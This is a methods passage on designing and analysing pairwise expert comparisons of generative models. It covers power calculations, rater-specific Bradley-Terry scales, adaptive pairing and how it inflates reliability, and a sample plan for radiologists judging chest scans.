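The plain table does not assume transitivity, and any reader can fit another model to it later, but its win rates are less precise than Bradley-Terry estimates. If the panel makes 720 comparisons, each of the 15 pairs gets 48, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points even if the votes are independent. Bradley-Terry also uses A's results against C to estimate A's lead over B, which is valid only if the scale fits. The pooled table also hides the specialist's votes by averaging them into the 68%.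 Publishing one table per rater would show them, but each cell would then hold only eight votes.

Each separate scale is fitted only to one rater's judgements, so unusual opinions are not given less weight. With 120 comparisons per rater, the estimated difference between two equally good generators has a standard error of about 0.4 in log-odds. The 95% interval for one generator's win rate over the other with that rater then runs from about 31% to 69%. A mild personal preference would be too small to detect, but the preference of the specialist who chose B nine times in ten would be clear.

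Fitting a separate scale for each rater still requires that rater's choices to be transitive. If one generator wins every comparison it appears in for a rater, the fit also needs a penalty or made-up results to keep that generator's score finite. The scales have different units, because more consistent raters get more widely spaced scores. Researchers should therefore compare raters' rankings or predicted win rates rather than average their raw scores.

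## Planning comparisons for a small expert panel

The models that account for differences between raters need several judgements from each expert, and often repeated pairs or outside answers too. Researchers cannot add these after the panel has finished, so they have to decide beforehand how many comparisons to collect, which pairs to compare, and who will judge each pair.

### How many judgements to collect

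Suppose a researcher wants to test whether generator A is better than B. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm in one study out of 20 when the generators are equal, and 80% power, which means that four studies out of five detect a real difference. If A's true win rate is p, the number of independent judgements needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

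| True win rate | Independent judgements | Hours at two minutes each | Hours at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 26 | 783 |
| 60% | 194 | 6.5 | 194 |
| 70% | 47 | 1.6 | 47 |

If correlated judgements produce a design effect of 2, the number of judgements needed doubles. Detecting a 60% win rate then takes 388 judgements, which is about 13 hours of work at two minutes each or 388 hours at one hour each.

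Lawyers comparing short legal drafts took about two minutes per pair, while the professionals recruited by Patwardhan and colleagues took over an hour. Three people graded each of three outputs per model on each of 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's full-time work for one person. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, but they still recommend using experts. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

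A panel of six may never reach the equivalent of 194 independent judgements, since its limit is 120 at an intraclass correlation of 0.05. Twelve people could reach 194 with 81 judgements each (972 in total), and 20 people could do so with 18 each (360 in total). For conclusions about experts in general, recruiting more people therefore takes far fewer judgements than lengthening the sessions.

Comparing five generators in pairs also means ten contests, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The simplest protection is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the judgements needed per contest from 194 to 330. Researchers can avoid most of that increase by naming in advance the one or two contests that matter.

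### New outputs or second opinions

A researcher who can collect 120 judgements comparing generators A and B can have 120 pairs of outputs judged once each or fewer pairs judged by several experts. In the WorldJen video study, votes on the same pair had a correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, 60 pairs judged twice provide as much information as 96 independent judgements, and 20 pairs judged by all six experts provide as much as 53. Judging new pairs is therefore better for ranking generators than repeating judgements on the same pairs. Repeat judgements are more useful when outputs are expensive to make or the verdict on a particular output matters, and they are the only way to measure agreement.

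The physician study in *MedSonor* used most of its comparisons for coverage. Two attending physicians and four residents listened to clinical recordings and compared answers from seven systems. Each physician made 120 comparisons, of which only 18 were common to all six. The work took each physician about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds per comparison, and paid 1,000 yuan.

Six physicians form 15 pairs, so the 18 shared comparisons provided at most 270 chances for two physicians to agree. Excluding "unjudgeable" votes left 255, and the physicians agreed in 152 of them (59.6%). Because those 255 all come from the same 18 comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Figures for smaller groups are even less certain. The two attending physicians, for example, agreed in 9 of 17 comparisons (52.9%).

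The table shows estimates of how much smaller the margin of error would have been with more overlap, assuming that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared comparisons.

| Comparisons shared by all six | Margin on agreement | Different comparisons within 720 judgements | Judgements needed to keep all 630 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (actual) | ±14 points | 630 | 720 |
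| 36 | ±10 points | 540 | 810 |
| 72 | ±7 points | 360 | 990 |
| 120 | ±5 points | 120 | 1,230 |

Sharing 72 comparisons without losing any coverage would have halved the margin and, at the physicians' pace, added only about three and a half hours of work and 2,250 yuan across the panel. If each comparison took an hour, it would have added 270 hours.

Spreading the overlap across more comparisons would have measured average agreement more precisely. Each comparison shared by all six physicians took five extra judgements, for a total of 90. Those 90 could instead have given 90 different comparisons one second opinion each, with every pair of physicians taking a turn. The margin would then have been about ±10 points instead of ±14. But any two physicians would have had only six comparisons in common, making it harder to notice one who disagrees with all the others.

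### Choosing pairs as the results come in

A panel can easily cover the ten pairs that five generators make, but 100 individual images make 4,950 pairs. Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to decide which of them to show next. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the version that a British project called e-scape used to rank about 350 school design portfolios:

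1. Pair the portfolios at random and give each winner a point.
2. For three more rounds, pair portfolios that have equal points, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. Fit scale values to all the results so far.
4. Pair each portfolio with one about 0.67 log-odds away, so that the stronger should win two times in three. Keep the number of judgements per portfolio even, and never show a judge the same pair twice.
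5. Refit after every round, and stop when the scale values are precise enough.

Choosing close pairs makes each comparison more informative because the result is harder to predict. The information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. A pair with odds of two to one gives about 90% of the maximum information, while a pair with odds of nine to one gives 36%. In e-scape, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

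Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, compared six ways of choosing pairs in simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds. They gave each sound a true score and a random spread, then reversed between 10% and 40% of the results to imitate mistakes, so at the highest rate even an obviously better sound lost four times in ten. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

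| Way of choosing pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | The baseline |
| Repeated knockout tournaments | No better than random, sometimes worse |
| Tree selection, a modified knockout | Usually better than random, rarely the best |
| Swiss tournament | Accurate scores with 16 or more sounds |
| Hybrid-MST, which picks the pairs expected to be most informative | The most dependable scores among the established methods |
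| Sort-MST, which links sounds with similar Elo ratings | The most accurate rankings, with scores about as good as Hybrid-MST's |

Sort-MST is Webb and Picinali's own proposal. When the results were very noisy, Sort-MST and the Swiss tournament could beat Hybrid-MST, possibly because noise distorts the calculation of which pair will be most informative.

That is useful for panels that make many mistakes, but the simulation is less informative about experts who disagree. Webb and Picinali wanted to allow for differences in expertise, but they modelled them only as random noise and gave no simulated listener distinct preferences. They leave how to combine different observers to future work.

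### How adaptive pairing inflated reliability

Researchers in school assessment usually summarise the quality of a scale with a coefficient called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the estimated scale values − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scale values

Reliability estimates how much of the spread between items is real rather than estimation error. In e-scape, the standard deviation of the portfolios' scale values was 4.45 times their typical standard error. The reliability was therefore 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

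*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which adaptive pairing substantially inflated this coefficient. It could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random and no item was better than another.

Adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient because it matches lucky early winners with each other. An item that wins three of its four comparisons against average opponents gets a scale value of ln 3, or 1.1. If its opponents are other early winners whose values already stand at 1, the same three wins out of four give it a value of 2.1. Early losers drift downwards in the same way. This stretches the scale, and the coefficient rises because the formula treats most of the extra spread as real.

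Critics objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so a follow-up study used 150 English essays from an examination for 16-year-olds. The coefficient was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 in a separate exercise with random pairing and different examiners. When the adaptive group's examiners compared 20 of the essays in nearly every combination, the results implied a corrected coefficient of 0.84. Despite its lower coefficient, the randomly paired scale correlated slightly better with outside measures of the essays.

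Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed those essays. The published scale values had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 when all the comparisons were combined. A penalty common in this field reduced the adaptive figure only to 3.76. A different penalty, which credits each item with a small fraction of a win and a loss against every other item, reduced it to 1.91. With random pairing, all the penalties they simulated worked well.

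An inflated reliability coefficient can hide disagreement. Kimbell describes a test in which two panels ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. Each panel had a reliability of 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 0.95 had measured how well another panel would reproduce the ranking, the correlation should have been close to 0.95. Adaptive pairing probably explains part of the gap, and the panels may have valued different things in an essay.

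The company behind the software later recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 log-odds apart and running at least 15 rounds before trusting the coefficient. Bramley agreed that this would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing would still be worthwhile. His doubt seems justified, because the wider gap removes most of adaptive pairing's advantage over random pairing. A pair at the original gap of 0.67 log-odds gives 90% of the maximum information, while a pair 1.5 log-odds apart gives about 60%. Random pairs give about 50% on average if the items' scale values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic.

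Recommendations on the number of comparisons also differ. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, conclude from 101 data sets that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and advise requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, the number needed in simulations, under cautious assumptions, for the reliability coefficient to be a safe estimate that is at most 0.10 too low. The scale itself may be good enough with far fewer comparisons. If raters hold different views of quality, even 41 may not be enough, because the coefficient can still be too high.

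High reliability also does not mean that experts judged the right thing. In Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), *Beyond reliability*, nine law examiners each made 90 adaptive comparisons of examination papers, some up to 4,000 words long. Reliability was 0.85 to 0.89, but fewer than half of the resulting grades exactly matched the original grades. Reviews of the discrepancies suggested that examiners had often favoured structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning. The examiners' median judging times were short.

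### A plan for five generators and six experts

Suppose five programs, A to E, generate chest scans, and six radiologists each have four hours to judge which of two scans looks more real. At two minutes per comparison, they can make 120 judgements each, or 720 in total. Adaptive pairing is unnecessary with only ten pairs of programs, and it would neglect the lopsided pairs that help to test whether one scale fits. One reasonable division is:

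| Use | Per radiologist | Total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | 80 | 480 | Scale values |
| Second opinions on colleagues' comparisons | 15 | 90 | Agreement between radiologists |
| Repeats of the radiologist's own comparisons | 10 | 60 | Each radiologist's consistency |
| Known-answer pairs | 15 | 90 | Accuracy |

**Pairs.** Each program makes one scan for each of 48 cases, such as a 60-year-old man with a collapsed left lung. Five scans form ten pairs, so 48 cases give 480 comparisons, 48 for every pair of programs. For each case, five radiologists judge two comparisons each and the sixth sits out:

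| Radiologist | Comparisons for case 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | B–E and C–D |
| 2 | A–C and D–E |
| 3 | B–D and A–E |
| 4 | C–E and A–B |
| 5 | A–D and B–C |
| 6 | None |

The assignments rotate from case to case until every radiologist has judged each pair of programs eight times. No radiologist sees the same scan twice in these 80 comparisons, so an earlier verdict on a scan cannot influence a later one.

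With five programs of similar quality, the 48 direct comparisons of A with B and the indirect evidence that Bradley-Terry uses together give about as much information as 120 direct comparisons. The plan therefore has 80% power to detect a win rate of about 63% if the judgements are independent, or 68% with a design effect of 2. It can't score individual scans, because each appears in only four of the 480 comparisons.

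**Second opinions and repeats.** Each radiologist gives 15 second opinions, three from each colleague's list, all on the eight cases missing from their own list. The ten repeats cover each pair of programs once, in a second session at least a few days later, with the sides swapped. The margins of error will be about ±10 points for agreement between radiologists and ±11 for a radiologist's agreement with themselves. Only a large gap between the two agreement rates would show that the radiologists have stable differences, so a study mainly about disagreement should devote more of its comparisons to second opinions and repeats.

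For each radiologist, every program appears on the left in half of its comparisons with each of the others. Each radiologist sees the cases in a different random order.

**Known answers.** A specialist outside the panel alters one scan in each of 15 pairs, for example by adding a blood vessel that leads nowhere. All six radiologists judge the same 15 pairs. A radiologist who guesses every time has less than a 2% chance of getting 12 or more right. In five of the pairs, the altered scan should be the sharper one, to catch radiologists who judge mainly by sharpness.

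The researchers should decide beforehand on what grounds to exclude a radiologist. In the essay study, one examiner was excluded who averaged one second per judgement and was inconsistent with the others. Judging that quickly is good evidence of carelessness, but disagreeing with the other raters is not good evidence by itself.

**Ties.** Radiologists can answer "no difference" or "cannot judge". *MedSonor* had the same two options and gives a workable set of rules. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and "cannot judge" votes are excluded. When several people have judged the same comparison, their votes are averaged before the fit so that this comparison doesn't outweigh the others. The repeats and known-answer pairs are left out of the fit.

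**Blinding.** All scans need the same size, file format and contrast settings. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

If each comparison took an hour, this plan would need 720 hours. If each expert gave 20 hours and a quarter of that time went to checks, 90 judgements would remain for the scale. Spread over five generators, these would be enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 78% or more, even if the judgements were independent. Dropping the two least interesting generators would lower that threshold to about 70%.

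### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per judgement. Each row gives the radiologist's number, the case, the two programs, which scan was on the left, the answer, the time taken, and whether the comparison was a repeat or had a known answer. Other researchers can then fit a separate scale for each radiologist or resample the data by radiologist. Studies should report median times, as Egelandsdal and Færstad did, because the recorded times can include breaks.

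The report itself should include:

- the exact question and instructions
- the win table, with ties shown separately
- the scale values, with intervals and a statement of what the researchers resampled
- predicted and observed win rates for all ten pairs
- agreement between radiologists and with themselves, with intervals
- each radiologist's score on the known-answer pairs
- any penalty used in the fit, and the rule for choosing pairs

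Researchers often leave out the last of these. Hamilton and Tawn found the school assessment literature "frustratingly unclear" about penalties. They also developed a way to correct inflated scales by simulating the adaptive pairing, but could not apply it to the 150 essays because details of the pairing program were unavailable.
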